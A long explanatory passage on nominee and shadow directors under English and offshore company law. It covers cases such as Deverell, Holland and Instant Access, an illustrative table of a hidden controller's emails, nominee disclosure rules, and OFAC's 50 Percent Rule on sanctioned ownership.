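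Between December 1995 and March 1996, Taylor signed three transactions in which IAMF gave up cash, loans and shares with a face value of about $192 million. Many of the loans were to the family's own companies. In return, IAMF received an interest in shares of the family's banking group, whose main bank was facing a run. The documents valued each share at $480 in December and $769 in January.

The trial judge found that Taylor had breached his duty but that the Ortegas had acted honestly. The Bahamian Court of Appeal thought even Taylor had done nothing wrong, and wondered how he could have discovered what was in the fund's interests. Lord Mance (2015), in *Central Bank of Ecuador and others v Conticorp SA and others*, rejected this view on behalf of the Privy Council. Taylor's job was to understand the fund's affairs and apply his own mind to its interests, "however paltry the amount he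 may be paid". He was in breach because he carried out instructions "blindly and ignorantly", and would have been even if the instructions had happened to be good. Whether the fund had lost money affected only what it could recover.

The Ortegas also argued that the letter was an agreement by the shareholders to limit Taylor's powers. Luis Ortega, who wrote it, accepted in his evidence that it did not bind Taylor to follow instructions he thought were against the fund's interests. If it had bound him, Lord Mance said, Bahamian law would have placed a director's duties on the people who imposed the restriction, so the argument failed either way. The Privy Council found the Ortegas liable for dishonestly bringing about Taylor's breaches and held that the fund could recover $191 million, according to JHA's *Privy Council reverses findings of fact in dishonesty case*.

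Other people's money was at risk in IAMF, but when a company is solvent and one person owns all of it, a nominee's obedience may harm nobody who can complain. *Ciban Management Corporation v Citco* (2020) concerned a British Virgin Islands company owned by Alberto Byington. He kept his name out of its affairs by having an associate pass instructions to its corporate director and registered agent. ICLR's *Ciban Management Corpn v Citco (BVI) Ltd and another* (2020), a law reporter's summary, calls these instructions "execution only". After about two years, the associate gave instructions in the same way, without Byington's knowledge, to have the company's property sold.

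The company sued the director and the agent for failing to check, and lost. The Privy Council held that Byington had given his associate apparent authority to speak for him, because Byington had set up the system. The defendants did not breach their duty of care by relying on that authority, according to RPC's *Hidden owners, ostensible authority and the Duomatic principle* (2020). The decision extended an older rule that the informal consent of all the shareholders can bind a company. The rule's limits include dishonesty and transactions that threaten the company's solvency or cause loss to its creditors, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *The Re Duomatic principle, ostensible authority and the consent of beneficial owners* (2020).

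If Example Trading is solvent and deals honestly, H can hardly sue the director for obeying H, and no one else has much reason to. If the company cannot pay its debts, a liquidator takes over its claims, including any against the director, and has an incentive to read the emails. This is one reason so many cases about obedient directors begin with a failed company.

A hidden controller might also try to use a company as the director. In one case, a company was a director of another company and did nothing in that role. Maitland Chambers' *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Hall & Nuttall* (2006) reports that the judge held that the man with absolute control of the corporate director was not a director himself, because he had taken no step to act as one. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 has since required British companies to have at least one human director. Every board is therefore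 supposed to include a human who owes the duties in person, which will matter when an AI system takes the hidden controller's place.

### Thirty-five minutes a year

Some people work as nominee directors for a living. In the 1990s, many residents of Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 people, hired themselves out in this way. The busiest was Philip Croshaw. *Stamping out the Sark Lark* (Piggott, 1999) reported that by January 1999 he was a director of 3,378 companies around the world, each paying between £50 and £400 for the use of his name. Working 2,000 hours a year, he could have spent about 35 minutes a year on each company.

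One of them was Oldham Vehicle Contracts, a car-hire firm that collapsed owing £570,000. Before the case was decided, The Irish Times' *Residents are tops in Sark Lark money spinner* reported the government's allegation that Croshaw was a front for the firm's real director, whom a court had already disqualified. In January 1999 Mr Justice Blackburne banned Croshaw from acting as a director of any British company. This appears to be the case that lawyers cite as *Official Receiver v Vass*. Piggott puts the number of British posts Croshaw held at 1,312, counting directorships and other positions, but The Irish Times had earlier reported at least 2,041 directorships.

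No rule limits how many directorships a person can hold, and Croshaw broke no law by taking on so many, but it counted against him that he could not have been doing the work. *'Fatal Blow' Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, quotes the judge's warning against someone who takes on a great many companies and then "totally abrogates responsibility". The number of directorships is strong evidence of this when someone directs thousands of trading companies, but weaker for a corporate lawyer who sits on the boards of 80 dormant subsidiaries that have no decisions to make. It also shows only that the director wasn't making the decisions, so an investigator still has to find out who was.

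A disqualification order bars a person from boards and, as vLex's *Re Blackspur Group Plc; Re Atlantic Computer Systems Plc and Others* sets out, from taking part "directly or indirectly" in promoting, forming or managing a company without a court's permission. It can last up to 15 years, according to government notes in WiredGov's *Hever Timeshare and Horse Racing Directors Disqualified*, and directors who accept that their conduct was unfit can give an undertaking instead of going to court. Breaking the ban is a crime. Under section 15 of the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, anyone involved in managing a company who knowingly acts on a disqualified person's instructions can become personally liable for the debts the company incurs while he does so. This includes a nominee who learns that H is disqualified and keeps following H's instructions.

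Bans have not ended the trade in nominee directorships. Guernsey had to bring its own case against Croshaw, who lost five more directorships as a result, and Piggott reported that Croshaw might still have more than 2,000 in Dublin and the Isle of Man. ICIJ later found that Sark's nominees had moved to places such as Cyprus, Dubai, Mauritius and Nevis. Eight people associated with one firm had between them been directors of 3,613 British companies and 1,830 companies in the British Virgin Islands.

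In a more recent case, Neville Taylor received more than £250,000 to become sole director of more than 400 companies that were nearing closure, or roughly £600 for each. A British government notice, *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies*, describes the arrangement as a scheme to undermine the insolvency system. In 12 of the companies he made little or no attempt to secure records and assets, and more than £7.6 million was unaccounted for.

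### Papers that tie a nominee to a principal

A person who puts a business in someone else's name needs protection in case the nominee dies, changes his mind or takes the shares. This protection is usually written down, and an investigator who finds the documents can use each one as evidence of the arrangement. The four declarations of trust, for example, would establish H's ownership of Example Trading.

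A power of attorney authorises someone to sign on another's behalf. If Example Trading gives H a general power of attorney, H can open its bank accounts and sell its property without involving the director. The document is good evidence of who could act, and the bank or land registry that relied on it often has a copy. But companies also grant narrow powers of attorney for ordinary reasons, such as letting a lawyer abroad complete a sale. An investigator therefore needs to know how wide the power is and who used it.

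If a director signs an undated letter of resignation, the principal can remove him at any time by filling in the date. The letter suggests that the director serves at someone's pleasure, though whoever holds a majority of the votes could dismiss him without it. Lenders commonly ask for such letters when they take a company's shares as security, but it is hard to explain why a "consultant" with no declared interest in the company would hold one.

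None of these papers proves that the director followed orders. Letters like the one Taylor received come closer, because they name the people who may give instructions, and the emails or faxes that follow show what he did with those instructions. Nominees sometimes answer that they were free to refuse. A lawyer for one of the former Sark directors told ICIJ that his client had "the right not to execute documents", but an investigator could reasonably ask when he last used that right.

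### When a court ignores a document

The right people can sign a document without intending to create the rights and obligations it sets out. The usual English test for such a sham comes from *Snook v London and West Riding Investments* (1967), a dispute about a refinanced car. Lord Justice Diplock defined a sham as acts or documents by which the parties intend to make it appear to other people, or to the court, that they are creating rights and obligations different from those they really mean to create. All the parties must share that intention. Snook's claim failed partly because the finance company that had taken his car was not part of any pretence.

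By this test, H's declarations of trust are not shams. H and the nominees intend them to take effect as written, and they probably describe the arrangement more accurately than any of its other papers. Registering the shares in the nominees' names isn't a sham either, since the nominees do become the legal owners. But suppose H, expecting trouble, signs a contract to sell the company to one of the nominees for £50,000. Neither of them expects the nominee to pay, and H keeps taking the profits. A court could find the sale a sham and treat H as the owner throughout.

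People who sign without reading may still meet the test. In *Midland Bank v Wyatt* (1995), a businessman signed a declaration giving his share of the family home to his wife and daughters, then put it in a safe and kept borrowing as if he still owned the share. He produced the declaration when the bank tried to recover its debt from the house. His wife had signed it too, without understanding it. The judge still found a sham, because someone who goes along with a pretence without knowing or caring what she is signing can count as sharing the intention behind it. The same reasoning could apply to a nominee who signs for a fee.

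Judges are reluctant to find that a transaction is a sham, because they generally assume that people mean the documents they sign, and even an odd or artificial bargain may be real. The best evidence is usually what happened afterwards, such as whether anyone paid the price and who received the dividends. OFAC, the American sanctions office, has its own account of sham transactions.

### Making nominees declare themselves

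All these methods depend on an investigator finding something, but governments have also tried making nominees come forward. In 2022 the FATF revised its Recommendation 24, on companies, to require countries to use at least one of three measures. They can require nominees to disclose their status and the identity of their nominator (the person they act for) to the company and to any relevant registry. They can license nominees and require them to keep records of whom they act for. Or they can ban nominees and enforce the ban.

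Singapore combines disclosure with licensing. Every Singapore company must have a director who lives there, so foreign owners have a lawful reason to hire one. Companies have had to keep a register of nominee directors since 2017 and one of nominee shareholders since 2022. Under laws that took effect in June 2025, they must also send this information to the national registry, which shows the public who is a nominee but reveals the nominators only to the authorities. Firms that form companies or supply directors as a business must register. A person can act as a nominee director as a business only if one of these firms has arranged the appointment and is satisfied that the person is fit for the job.

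Britain requires less disclosure. An accurate PSC filing names the person behind a nominee shareholder, but a British company's filings don't state which directors are nominees. Anyone who acts as a nominee director by way of business must register with a supervisor under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 and identify their clients. The regulations don't cover a brother-in-law who does it once as a favour.

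One objection to requiring nominees to disclose their status is that only honest ones will comply, since some clients are paying for concealment. ICIJ quotes the brochure of a nominee who had bought the title Lord Stubbington and promised to serve "without arousing suspicion that he is a nominee only". He could not have kept that promise in a country where the public register listed him as a nominee, but a client who wanted concealment would have gone elsewhere or asked him not to disclose his status.

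Supporters of disclosure reply that keeping quiet then becomes an offence, and one that is easier to prove than control. Singapore's definition covers a director who is "accustomed or under an obligation" to act on another person's directions. Proving that a director was accustomed to obey takes a pattern of instructions and responses over time, which is the same evidence a court needs to establish hidden control. But a single document can prove an obligation. If investigators found the director's signed promise to follow H's instructions and no entry in the register, they would not need to reconstruct two years of emails. The reply is weaker when the promise was only spoken, as it might be between relatives.

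Licensing avoids more of the difficulty, because a prosecutor need only show that someone ran the business without a licence, not who controlled the companies involved. A couple from Sark, Michael and Belinda Doyle, had been refused a licence but are believed to have acted as nominee directors of 300 companies. International Adviser, a financial trade publication, reports that they went to prison for running a regulated business without a licence and for obstructing justice, and were each banned from being directors for 15 years.

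The penalties have to be large enough to deter. Singapore raised its maximum fine for breaching the rules on nominee registers from S$5,000 to S$25,000. A wealthy hidden controller could treat that as a business expense, but a nominee earning a few hundred pounds per company could not, unless his client paid it. The nominee is also the easiest person for investigators to find. Once he faces a charge, he has a reason to hand over the declaration of trust and tell them who emails him instructions.

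## How a court decides that someone is a shadow director

Under section 251 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a shadow director is a person "in accordance with whose directions or instructions" the company's directors "are accustomed to act". This test does not depend on who owns the shares. Suppose the nominee director of Example Trading Ltd hands over two years of emails in which H tells him what to sign and whom to pay. A court can use these emails to determine whose instructions the board followed.

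Judges now apply these words, which date from 1917, to more people than they did in the early 1990s.

### The words of section 251

A "person" can be a company as well as a human being, so a parent company that gives its subsidiary's board orders can be a shadow director. (Whether software could be a person is a separate question.)

A court decides for itself whether a message was a "direction or instruction", whatever the sender and the recipient called it. Conduct can amount to an instruction. If a director sends every contract to someone else and signs only those that come back with a tick, the tick is probably an instruction.

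"The directors" is plural, so controlling one member of a larger board is not enough. In 2004 Mr Justice Hart required "all the directors, or at least a consistent majority of them", according to a note of the case, *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others*. A year later, in *Ultraframe v Fielding*, Mr Justice Lewison settled on a "governing majority". His reasons appear in a later judgment, *Instant Access Properties v Rosser* (published by the barristers' chambers 7KBW, 2018). He reasoned that a formally appointed director owes duties to the company even if he never does anything, so it would be odd if a controller could escape liability because one director did nothing and therefore did not follow his instructions.

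In 2014 the government considered extending the definition to people who control only one director. Witney reports that even those who suggested the change thought it might interfere with joint ventures and private equity, where an investor often appoints only one director. The government dropped the idea. This does not help H, because Example Trading has only one director.

"Accustomed" means that the directors must be in the habit of following the person's instructions, so one instruction is not enough. Mr Justice Lewison held in *Ultraframe* that when the habit forms, the person does not retrospectively become a shadow director from the first instruction. Transactions made before the habit formed are unaffected.

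The section also has exceptions. A solicitor whose advice the board always takes is not a shadow director for that reason alone. This exception covers advice given "in a professional capacity", so it would probably not protect an accountant who had started choosing which suppliers the company paid. Parent companies have a narrower exception. A parent that habitually instructs its subsidiary's board is not, for that reason alone, subject to a director's general duties, the rules on transactions that need shareholders' approval, or the rules on contracts with a sole shareholder who is a director. It can still be liable as a shadow director under insolvency law. According to Witney, Parliament added exceptions in 2015 for people who give instructions under a power in legislation and for ministers who issue guidance.

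### From puppet master to real influence

*Re Hydrodam (Corby) Ltd*, reported in 1994, concerned a company whose only directors were two other companies in the Channel Islands. When it failed, its liquidator sued its ultimate parent, Eagle Trust, and everyone on Eagle Trust's board. Two of the board members asked Mr Justice Millett to dismiss the claims against them, and he did. Millett described a shadow director as someone who claims not to be a director and "lurks in the shadows, sheltering behind others", as quoted by Lord Hope (2010) in *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs*.

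Millett thought a court might infer that a company's board took orders from someone merely because all its directors were companies. But if Eagle Trust's board had given the orders, the shadow director was Eagle Trust, not its directors, because they had acted on its behalf. A liquidator who finds that a company gave the orders may therefore be unable to treat that company's directors as shadow directors.

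In *Re Unisoft*, also reported in 1994, Mr Justice Harman looked for a puppet master whose orders the directors regularly carried out. This test suits nominees who sign whatever they are sent, but it is harder to apply to a board that discusses each instruction and complains before complying.

The government met this difficulty when it tried to disqualify two men, John Deverell and Peter Hopkins. Vistra's *The Deverell case*, by a corporate-services firm, quotes the trial judge's view that a board under a shadow director does what it is told and exercises "no or at least no substantial independent judgement". The government appealed, and in 2000 the Court of Appeal rejected that requirement. A published note, *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another* (spellings of the name vary), sets out Lord Justice Morritt's five propositions:

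1. Courts should read the definition in the light of its purpose, which in disqualification law is to protect the public. They should not read it narrowly merely because disqualification resembles a punishment.
2. The aim is to identify people "with real influence in the corporate affairs of the company", other than professional advisers. The influence need not extend to everything the company does.
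3. Whether a communication was a direction or instruction is an objective question. It will often be enough to prove what the person communicated and what happened next. Neither side need have understood it as an order, and the label they gave it is only one factor.
4. Advice from someone who is not acting as a professional adviser can count, because advice, directions and instructions are all forms of guidance.
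5. Proof that the directors were subservient, or gave up their discretion, is sufficient but not necessary.

Morritt added that if the directors usually took a person's advice, it does not matter that they used their own judgment when he gave none. Nor does it matter that they considered each of his instructions first, if they habitually acted on them.

Morritt also thought that judges had made too much of metaphors such as puppets and cat's paws, which imply more control than the statute requires. A shadow director does not have to hide, either. His example was an owner who lives abroad, uses a local board to run the company, and occasionally tells the board what to do, with the knowledge of everyone concerned.

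In *Shadow directors*, the law firm CMS called this reading considerably wider than the trial judge's, but understood it to require influence over the company's core activities. Someone who chose only the office furniture would presumably not qualify. In *Re Mea Corporation*, by contrast, two men decided how three companies used their trading income and paid their trade creditors. The judge held that this made them directors or shadow directors, according to Maitland Chambers' *Re Mea Corporation Ltd*.

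"Real influence" describes the purpose of the definition in section 251 and does not replace it. The phrase is looser than anything in the section, and on its own it would cover many bankers and some spouses. A claimant must still show that the person gave instructions and that the directors habitually acted on them. Witney, writing 16 years after *Deverell*, still thought it "quite hard" to become a shadow director. *Deverell* reduced the need to prove what the directors were thinking. That makes an investigator's job easier, because an email and the bank transfer that followed it are easier to find than evidence that a director had stopped exercising independent judgment.

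### Lenders, suppliers and large shareholders

A bank may refuse to lend unless a company sells a warehouse, and a supermarket may tell a small supplier what to charge. In *Ultraframe*, Mr Justice Lewison accepted that a lender may watch what happens to its money and attach conditions to its support. It does not become a shadow director just by doing so, even if the directors feel that they have little choice. He thought the same of powerful customers and suppliers.

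Witney mentions an earlier case, *Re PTZFM*, in which it mattered that the lenders were defending their own interests and that the directors were free to refuse the offer.

Australian courts drew a similar line in *Buzzle Operations v Apple Computer Australia*. Buzzle was a chain of computer shops formed by a merger of Apple resellers, with Apple as its main supplier and a secured creditor. After Buzzle failed, its liquidator argued that Apple and one of its executives had been shadow directors. The liquidator lost at trial in 2010 and on appeal in 2011, even though the Australian definition covers a person's "instructions or wishes", which is wider than the British wording. Apple had set demanding terms to protect itself, and Buzzle's directors had made their own commercial decision to accept them. In an earlier Australian case, which Lord Justice Morritt drew on in *Deverell*, the judge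 had asked where "the focus of effective decision-making" lay, and in *Buzzle* it was still with the board.

A board with no money may be no freer to refuse its bank than a nominee is to refuse H. The cases differ because the bank is bargaining over its own loan. It can say what it will do with that loan, and the directors then decide what the company will do. If the bank started telling them every week which creditors to pay, it would be deciding what the company did, and its argument that it was only protecting its loan would weaken as the instructions continued.

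Influential shareholders have some of the same protection. In *Smithton v Naggar*, a company formerly called Hobart Capital Markets sued Guy Naggar over losses it suffered when two clients he had introduced became insolvent. Naggar chaired Dawnay Day International, which held just over half of the votes in Hobart, and he had connections with several of Hobart's major clients, according to vLex's *Appeal Court Guidance On De Facto Directors*. Hobart argued that he should have disclosed his conflicts of interest as a director would. National Law Review reports that he was neither a shadow director nor a de facto director. He had plenty of influence, but a majority shareholder's chairman can be expected to have views about the company and express them.

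### Directors who sometimes refuse

*Instant Access* shows how a judge assesses the evidence when the directors did not always obey. The company marketed overseas property and went into liquidation in 2008. Its liquidators claimed that two men, Moore and Rosser, had been running it without being on the board. The formal directors were Mrs Gifford, an accountant with a small practice and no real business experience, and a company called Lumley.

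Mr Justice Morgan found that Gifford had become a director because it did not suit Moore or Rosser to be one. The man who acted for Lumley testified that Lumley was Moore and Rosser's nominee and took their instructions. A senior manager accepted in cross-examination that everyone did what Rosser said. A note on Gifford's computer listed 16 things Rosser had done, including having the "final say on all agreements/contracts".

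Morgan treated the note with some caution because it appeared to date from 2008, when the people still at the company had a reason to blame Rosser for its troubles. Gifford also appeared to have written letters and meeting notes in about 2005 and dated them 2003 and 2004. But other witnesses and documents confirmed much of the note's content. Morgan also pointed out that Rosser's reports to board meetings were ambiguous evidence, since a board can ask an outsider for a report without taking orders from him.

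Gifford sometimes refused. When the company agreed to share a commission with Leadenhall, an offshore company in which both men had an interest, Moore wanted Leadenhall to have 90%. Gifford would not agree, and the companies eventually split it 50/50. Morgan still held that she was accustomed to act on the men's instructions, and that both men were shadow directors for at least some of the company's activities.

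But the judge could not find that she had simply followed orders on the Leadenhall agreement, the deal the liquidators were attacking. The liquidators also did not show that half the commission was too much for the work Leadenhall did, so that part of their claim failed. Proving a habit of following someone's orders establishes that he is a shadow director, but not that he was behind any particular decision or that the decision harmed the company.

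### Example Trading's emails

The nominee at Example Trading is more obedient than Gifford, but not completely obedient. These are seven of the emails H sent him in the spring after his appointment.

| H's email | What the director did | How a court would probably treat it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March: sign the attached lease and return it today | Signed it 20 minutes later | An instruction, which he followed |
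| 10 March: pay Northgate Supplies now and leave the tax bill | Paid Northgate and not the tax | An instruction on a central matter, which he followed |
| 17 March: "I'd drop the Leeds supplier, but it's your decision" | Dropped the supplier that afternoon | Advice in form, but H is not a professional adviser, so it could count as a direction |
| 24 March: why did sales fall in February? | Sent the figures | A question, which any investor might ask |
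| 2 April: give the cleaning contract to my cousin | Hired a cheaper firm | An instruction, which he refused |
| 9 April: forwards a solicitor's warning about a contract, without comment | Amended the contract | Professional advice from the solicitor, and weak evidence against H |
| 16 April: do not file the accounts until I tell you | Left them unfiled | An instruction, which he followed by doing nothing |

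The statute sets no minimum number of instructions for a habit. After the lease, the director has followed only one instruction, which is not a habit in the ordinary sense. By 16 April he has followed three clear instructions and one piece of advice in six weeks, all on important matters. H's lawyer could still argue that he was a new director learning the job, but that argument is hopeless if the rest of the two years look the same. The director's refusal in April hardly helps H, because it concerned the cleaning, and he gave way on the more important matter of the creditors.

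The proportion of instructions that a director followed matters as well as the number. If he followed 30 of 32 instructions, that would be strong evidence that the person giving them was a shadow director, but 30 of 300 would be much weaker evidence.

A single standing instruction can also produce a habit. If H had sent one email saying "Pay any invoice I have initialled", and the director had then paid 200 of them, a court would surely look at the 200 payments rather than the one email, because the definition is about how the directors are accustomed to act.

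The date on which someone becomes a shadow director can matter. Under *Ultraframe*, H was probably not yet a shadow director when the director signed the lease on 3 March. If the lease ruined the company, the liquidator will need evidence that H gave earlier instructions, perhaps by telephone, or will need another kind of claim. The director's private letter promising to sign whatever H sent him would help explain why he signed so fast, but it would not by itself make H a shadow director. Unlike the test for the register of people with significant control, section 251 requires the directors actually to act on the instructions.

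### Doing a director's job without the title

H might also negotiate with suppliers, hire staff and instruct solicitors personally. H might then be a de facto director, someone who acts as a director without a valid appointment. For well over a century the term meant people whose appointments had been defective or had ended. In *Holland*, Lord Collins could find no case before the 1980s that applied it to anyone else. Judges then extended it to people no company had tried to appoint.

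Mr Justice Millett said in *Hydrodam* that a person would seldom, if ever, be both a shadow director and a de facto director. Later judges disagreed. In *Re Kaytech International plc* (1999), Lord Justice Robert Walker said that both roles involve "real influence" in the governance of a company, and that this influence may be open, concealed or a mixture of the two.

In *Smithton*, Lady Justice Arden summarised how a court decides whether someone is a de facto director. The court asks whether the person was part of the system by which the company was governed and took on a director's role in it. It looks at everything he did as a whole, not at his job title. It also considers whether the company or outsiders regarded him as a director. His sincere belief that he was not one is no defence. Being consulted about the board's decisions, or asked to approve them, does not generally make someone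 a director, because he does not make the decisions himself. A single act might be enough in an exceptional case, whereas a person is a shadow director only if the board habitually follows his instructions.

The Supreme Court divided three to two over the limits of this idea in *Holland*. Michael Holland and his wife ran a business that handled pay and tax for contractors, mostly in information technology. In 1999 they set up what became a group of 42 companies, each with about 50 contractors as employees and shareholders. Keeping each company's annual profits below £300,000 was supposed to secure a lower rate of corporation tax. The sole director of all 42 companies was another company, whose directors were the Hollands.

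The contractors submitted timesheets, and software calculated each person's dividend. The software then produced minutes of a directors' meeting and added a copy of Holland's signature. Hope notes that these minutes were the only authority for paying the dividends.

The tax plan failed because the law treated Holland as controlling all the companies, so they had to share one £300,000 limit. The companies had paid dividends without setting aside enough for tax, and were about £3.5 million short. The tax authority, their only creditor, argued that Holland had been a de facto director of every company and should repay the unlawful dividends.

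Lords Hope, Collins and Saville disagreed. Holland had made the decisions, but everything he did was within his role as a director of the corporate director. As long as that was so, Hope said, the law should attribute his acts to that role alone. Collins added that otherwise anyone who was the guiding mind of a sole corporate director would automatically be a director of the company it directed. Parliament had already dealt with the problem by requiring every company to have a human director, and he thought any further extension was a matter for Parliament.

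Lord Walker called this reasoning "the most arid formalism". Holland founded the business and made all its important decisions, and Walker considered him the human cause of the unlawful payments. Walker feared that the ruling would help cautious people use artificial structures to protect themselves from creditors. Lord Clarke agreed, and saw no reason why Holland could not have acted as a director of both companies at once.

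The majority and minority disagreed mainly about whether one act can count in two capacities. The majority's answer gives people who run corporate directors some certainty about what they may safely do. The minority's answer is closer to the approach in *Deverell*, which focuses on what a person actually did rather than on formal roles. The tax authority could not avoid the problem by calling Holland a shadow director, because it had sued under section 212 of the Insolvency Act 1986, which does not cover shadow directors.

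*Holland* would give H little protection at Example Trading, where a human director receives the orders. H would be better protected giving the orders as a director of a parent company, because under the reasoning in *Hydrodam* the parent might then be the shadow director instead of H.

A decision of 28 August 2026 concerned someone who both gave the orders and did the work. Solicitors Journal's *Cavendish IP Solutions v On And On Consultants* (2026) reports that the company managed residential property for an offshore entrepreneur. Its registered director held the shares as a nominee, looked after construction, and signed what he was given. Another man ran the finances, decided which creditors to pay, instructed the solicitors, dealt with employment contracts, and eventually put the company into liquidation. He took money out through a consultancy that was nominally his wife's.

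Mr Justice Fancourt found that there were no board meetings or documented decisions. He held that the man was a shadow director, because the nominee was accustomed to follow his instructions, and also a de facto director. The court had barred the defendants from defending the claim because of their serious failures to disclose documents, so only the judge questioned the witnesses. The decision therefore illustrates the test clearly but doesn't show how it would fare against a full defence. The claim was also against the man and the consultancy, not the offshore owner for whom he ran the business, so a shadow director may himself be acting on someone else's instructions.

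### What a shadow director is liable for

Once a court has found that H is a shadow director, it has to decide which duties H owed. Some are in sections of the Companies Act that mention shadow directors by name. It is harder to decide whether H also owed the general duties, such as loyalty, care and avoiding conflicts of interest.

In *Ultraframe*, Mr Justice Lewison thought that a typical shadow director, who influences the company only indirectly, would not usually owe it a duty of loyalty, especially if he had been serving his own interests all along. Critics found this perverse, and Mr Justice Newey took a different view in *Vivendi v Richards* in 2013. Murray Richards was a consultant to a company called Centenary, and the claimants alleged that he and its formal director, Stephen Bloch, had caused it to make nine payments totalling more than £10 million, according to Burges Salmon's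 *Do shadow directors owe duties too*. Newey held that a shadow director will normally owe a duty of good faith, at least when giving instructions to the board, because a person who uses the board's powers can reasonably be expected to use them for the company.

Mr Justice Morgan later suggested in *Instant Access* that Lewison and Newey disagreed less than they seemed to, since Lewison had accepted that some shadow directors owe fiduciary duties and Newey had only said that they normally do. But Morgan thought Lewison was probably wrong about self-interest, because a person who gives orders for their own benefit may still owe the company a duty of loyalty and be in breach of it.

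Section 170(5) used to leave judges to decide whether and how far directors' general duties applied to shadow directors. Parliament changed it in 2015, and it now applies those duties "where and to the extent that they are capable of so applying". Witney argues that this is too rigid. A director's duty to avoid conflicts can extend to business opportunities he comes across in his spare time. An appointed director can ask the board to approve a conflict, and many companies' constitutions relax the rule for directors appointed by an investor. A shadow director may have neither protection. Witney worries about the shareholder who helps a board through a crisis and is later surprised to learn that this made him a shadow director. To avoid that risk, shareholders may stay away, and a lender may call in its loan instead of helping.

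Another disadvantage Morgan identified is that a court can excuse an appointed director who broke a duty but acted honestly and reasonably, but not a shadow director who did the same. He left open whether a shadow director can be liable for doing nothing. An appointed director has to act if the company is in trouble, but if H stops sending emails, it is unclear whether H has failed in a duty or has stopped being involved.

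These doubts may matter little for most hidden controllers. Morgan thought it could well be right to hold a shadow director liable for a loss if the directors followed an instruction that he had given and meant them to follow. If H tells the director to transfer £200,000 to H's brother for nothing, the court does not need a complete theory of shadow directors' duties to decide whether H is liable.

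Wrongful trading is a separate liability under section 214 of the Insolvency Act 1986, which expressly covers shadow directors. It applies to someone who knew, or ought to have realised, that the company had no reasonable prospect of avoiding an insolvent liquidation or administration. Unless that person then took every step they should have taken to limit the creditors' losses, the court can order them to contribute to the company's assets. A liquidator considering such a claim would be interested in H's email telling the director to pay Northgate and leave the tax bill, particularly if earlier tax demands were still unpaid.

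A court can also disqualify a shadow director from running companies. Since 2015 it has also been able to disqualify a person who instructed an unfit director to do the things that led to that director's disqualification. Witney explains that this rule applies to someone who instructed a single director. It therefore covers some of the people the government had decided to leave out of the definition in section 251.

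### Why the finding usually comes late

Nearly all these cases began after a company had failed. As with claims against obedient nominees, usually only a liquidator with access to the company's emails will bring a claim, because until one is appointed, the directors who would decide to sue are taking orders from the defendant. A liquidator can also sell the claim to someone more willing to pursue it. Vivendi had taken over its claim from Centenary's liquidators, according to Brown (2014), in *Vivendi SA v Richards [2013] EWHC 3006 (Ch)*, and the claimant in *Cavendish* also acquired its claim from a liquidator.

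A sale of the company can have a similar effect, because the new owners can appoint directors who owe the old controller nothing. In March 2005, while the people behind Instant Access were preparing to sell the company, an adviser drafted a note for Rosser. The adviser warned that new directors might accuse Rosser and two others of having made secret profits as shadow directors, and recommended disclosing everything to the shareholders and having them approve it. The judgment, as published by 7KBW, reproduces the note.

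A court's finding can come many years after the events. In *Cavendish*, the judge found in August 2026 that the man behind the nominee had known from mid-2012 that the company was trading while insolvent. Creditors could have used that information some 14 years earlier. The ordinary six-year time limit for the claim had passed, and Solicitors Journal reports that the claimant got round it only by proving dishonesty. The damages for letting the company's debts grow came to more than £900,000.

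## How US sanctions law treats property held by a front

American sanctions law starts with ownership because a bank deciding whether to release a payment cannot wait for a court's finding, but can often work out ownership from documents. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers the sanctions.

When OFAC sanctions someone, it puts the name on a public list and the person's property becomes "blocked", or frozen. An American bank that holds the person's account must stop withdrawals and report the account to OFAC. The person still owns the money but cannot use it without OFAC's permission. Blocking applies to property that is in the United States or that an American person or company holds or controls. Americans also may not trade with the sanctioned person or provide services to them. The rules cover a payment between two foreign companies if it passes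 through the United States, as dollar payments often do. OFAC defines property to include future and contingent interests, so sanctions can freeze a right to be paid next year as well as a bank balance.

### Adding up the stakes

OFAC does not try to list every company that a sanctioned person owns. Under its 50 Percent Rule, a company is automatically blocked if sanctioned persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company is not on any list.

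OFAC published the rule in February 2008. At first it told companies informally that it would not add together the stakes of several sanctioned persons, so a company was not blocked if two of them owned 30% each, according to *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance* by the law firm White & Case. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property* (2014) changed this, and the stakes now count together. The trade lawyer Torres points out in *Old Rule, New Risk* (2026) that this applies even if OFAC sanctioned the owners under different programmes. For example, one owner might be a drug trafficker and the other a Russian official.

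Suppose X, a sanctioned person, owns 50% of company A, and A owns 30% of company B. Another sanctioned person, Y, owns 20% of B directly. Because X owns half of A, A is blocked, and all of its 30% stake in B counts. Adding Y's 20% makes 50%, so B is blocked too. Multiplying the percentages to work out shares of B's profits would give 15% for X and 20% for Y, or 35% in all, and would wrongly suggest that B is not blocked. If X owned only 49% of A, A would not be blocked and none of its stake would count, so only Y's 20% of B would.

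Nobody publishes a complete list of the companies the rule blocks, as JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* notes, so software that checks customers' names against OFAC's list will miss many of these companies. Torres gives the example of Microsoft, which paid OFAC a settlement in 2023 after its screening failed to identify customers who were not on the list themselves but whose owners were.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department copied the rule for export controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps lists of foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The new Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties together owned 50% or more, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

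The Affiliates Rule had been in force for about six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. The suspension was part of a trade deal with China but applied to every country. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) explained that the rule would return automatically unless BIS acted. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return to 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce between the two countries. As of December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is therefore not in force, but OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, which the suspension never covered, still applies.

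### Control without ownership

The 50 Percent Rule applies to ownership, not control. If a sanctioned person owns 49% of a company, chooses its directors and tells them what to sign, the rule does not block the company. The British and European tests can also cover a company that a sanctioned person controls without owning.

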